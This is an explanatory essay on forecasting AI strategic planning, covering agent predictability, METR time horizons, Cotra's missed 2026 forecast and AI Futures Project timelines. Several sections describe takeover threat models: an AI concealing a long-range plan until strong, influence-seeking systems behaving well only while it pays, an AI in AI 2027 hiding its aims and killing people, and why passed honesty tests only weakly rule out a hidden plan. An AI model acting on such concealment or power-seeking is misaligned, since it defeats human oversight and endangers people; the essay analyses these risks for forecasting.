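A chess player's goal is known, and ratings measure players' skill. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points on average. Open-ended tasks often have neither a known goal nor a skill rating.

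If Ana knows that her agent wants the factory permit and is good at getting permits, she can expect a permit without guessing which site it will be for. If she doesn't know what the agent wants, knowing its skill helps her much less, because a more skilled agent can bring about more outcomes. She could still make the weaker forecast that an agent with almost any large project will probably want money, just as a driver going a long way will probably stop for petrol, wherever the trip ends. But as Tarsney showed, predicting how an agent will trade one advantage against another takes some knowledge of its goals.

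Skill also has to affect the outcome. Kasparov would have no advantage at roulette, and parts of business and politics may be closer to roulette than to chess.

An agent that pursues one useful position after another may have no settled destination to predict, but its next step can be easier to guess because it depends mostly on what looks useful now. If Ana's purchasing agent has just reached its spending limit, it will probably ask for a higher one. Guesses about later steps soon become unreliable. The program that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to four-in-a-row players predicted 41 per cent of their moves. If its successes were independent, it would predict four consecutive moves correctly only about 3 per cent of the time.

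Forecasters can deal with this by working one step at a time. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, by covering the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that version and repeated the process. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises, so even a careful step-by-step forecast can leave the outcome open.

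### A hidden plan or a slow handover

Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on how forecasters expect AI to plan. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI hides its long-range plan until it is strong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks failure probably won't be a sudden takeover by a malicious AI, and describes two alternatives.

The first scenario unfolds slowly. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which isn't always what they want. For example, it is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI takes over more decisions, the figures keep improving while the things they are supposed to measure get worse, and people gradually lose the ability to change course, even if no AI intends this.

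In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, much as competition favours companies that grow. Such systems may behave well as long as that brings them more influence. The breakdown comes suddenly, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when many systems fail together and people depend on them too heavily to recover.

Christiano described the point of no return in another way in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. If people delegate their work to 100 billion AI workers, those workers together become far more powerful than humanity. Almost everyone doing anything in the world is then an AI that doesn't want the change reversed.

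*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops the slow version. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI does most of this better and more cheaply, people lose the influence that this need gives them, even if no AI ever makes a coordinated attempt to take power. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

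| Forecast | How far ahead the AI has to plan | What people would see beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden plan and a sudden seizure of control | Far enough to wait for a good opportunity, possibly years | Good behaviour and growing trust, perhaps after weaker AIs had tried something similar and failed |
| Influence-seeking behaviour and a sudden breakdown | Possibly no further than the next gain in influence | Heavy dependence on AI, with smaller failures that developers fix one by one |
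| Gradual loss of human influence | No further than each task | Good official figures that fit people's experience less and less, fewer human decisions and a falling share of income from human work |

Evidence that AI agents plan only a short way ahead makes the hidden plan less likely, at least until the agents improve. It hardly affects the forecast of gradual loss, which requires only that AI do ordinary tasks well and cheaply and that competitors keep adopting it.

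Good behaviour is weak evidence against a hidden plan. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI has one. An AI with a hidden plan would pass an honesty test 95 per cent of the time, and one without would pass 99 per cent of the time. If the AI passes, the forecaster's estimate falls only to 9.6 per cent. If it fails, the estimate rises to 36 per cent. The forecast could therefore change very little for years and then rise sharply after a single failed test.

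People can check the forecast of gradual loss year by year, but the signs are ambiguous. For example, the share of income from human work would also fall if people lived comfortably on what AI produced. A better sign is whether people can still take decisions back from AI. Ana may be better off with an agent doing her purchasing, but she has lost some control if nobody in the company could do it without the agent.

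Several of these forecasts could come true together. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, people hand more and more authority to an AI that hides its aims, and it kills them once it no longer needs them. A slow loss of influence could also end in violence if armies had come to rely on AI. So even if people lose influence gradually at first, that is not much evidence against a sudden end.

### How a 24-hour forecast fell behind

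Forecasts of when AI will be able to plan strategically often start from METR's task time horizon, which is measured in human working time. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted what the longest would be at the end of the year. The time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. Growth might have sped up recently, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40.

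In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was weak evidence by itself. Cotra was more impressed that the model could solve most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time, with ten months of the year still to go. Cotra's new guess was that agents' time horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

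*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is well above Cotra's January median and near the top of the range, but less than half of the March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

Most of the January error came from the growth rate. A time horizon of five hours in mid-January grows to 19 hours by the end of December if it doubles every six months, and to 46 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives.

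Many others made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

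### From task length to strategy

A longer time horizon may not mean better strategy, because long projects tend to consist of shorter ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each action depends on the one before. They can share a month-long project, and teams almost always divide projects that would take one person years. Cotra suggests that many very long software projects may be collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, an AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others.

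Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Much of the strategy is in deciding how to divide the work, as when Ana decides which stages her company should go through. METR avoids counting trivially divisible work as one long task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. But a long task can still be easy to divide sensibly, especially if it is well specified.

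Some forecasters still infer a date directly from the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, interprets tenfold growth a year as suggesting a median of about three years until AI matches people's general abilities, although it expects growth to slow.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a model with more steps. It estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will automate *research taste* (judging which experiments are worth running), and then how quickly AI will improve as a result. The group originally used task length only in the first step, to estimate how much computing power it would take to build an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

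In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and possibly no finite one does. A good team can keep working on a project of any length, so an AI that fully replaced it might have no upper limit on its time horizon.

Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will take less time than the last. Suppose the time horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. In three years it would be about 41,000 hours, or 20 years of one person's work. If the first doubling took 3.6 months but each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the time horizon would become infinite at the end of those three years. The current data can't settle which forecast is right. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability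 has units of equal size, so whether progress is speeding up depends on the choice of measure.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

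Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 needed, and a doubling time of five months. The uplift above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The starting figure is very uncertain. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The wait is 33 months if the uplift starts at 1.2 and 13 months if it starts at 4. Even so, task length, revenue and uplift gave similar dates in the full model.

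Three months later, the group's forecasts moved sharply for reasons that had little to do with task length. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large contribution by November.

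All the forecasters in the group now think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Once it does, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Those tasks include strategic planning by definition, so the forecast doesn't measure it separately.

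### Does strategy follow from coding?

AI abilities in different fields tend to grow together. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though it expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. How long strategy lags behind coding depends heavily on how fast AI's time horizon for strategy grows, which nobody has measured well. If that horizon is a hundred times shorter than the one for coding but doubles just as often, every 3.6 months, strategy lags by about two years. If it doubles once a year, AI needs between six and seven years to reach the level it has already reached in coding.

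Growth may well be slower in strategy, where work is hard to check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Naam points out that the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or projections from METR's chart implied.

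But the AI Futures Project's forecast doesn't require coding skill to turn directly into strategic skill. If AI speeds up AI research, researchers may find better ways to train judgement sooner than past trends suggest. Much then depends on METR's estimate of this speedup at Anthropic, which outsiders can't easily check. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

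Research taste is also only one kind of strategic ability. A researcher who chooses a poor experiment often finds out within weeks, and the result doesn't depend on how an opponent responds. Ana may not know for years whether she chose the right factory site, and her rivals will respond to her choice. AI could therefore take over most AI research in 2027 and still be no better than an experienced manager at choosing where to build.
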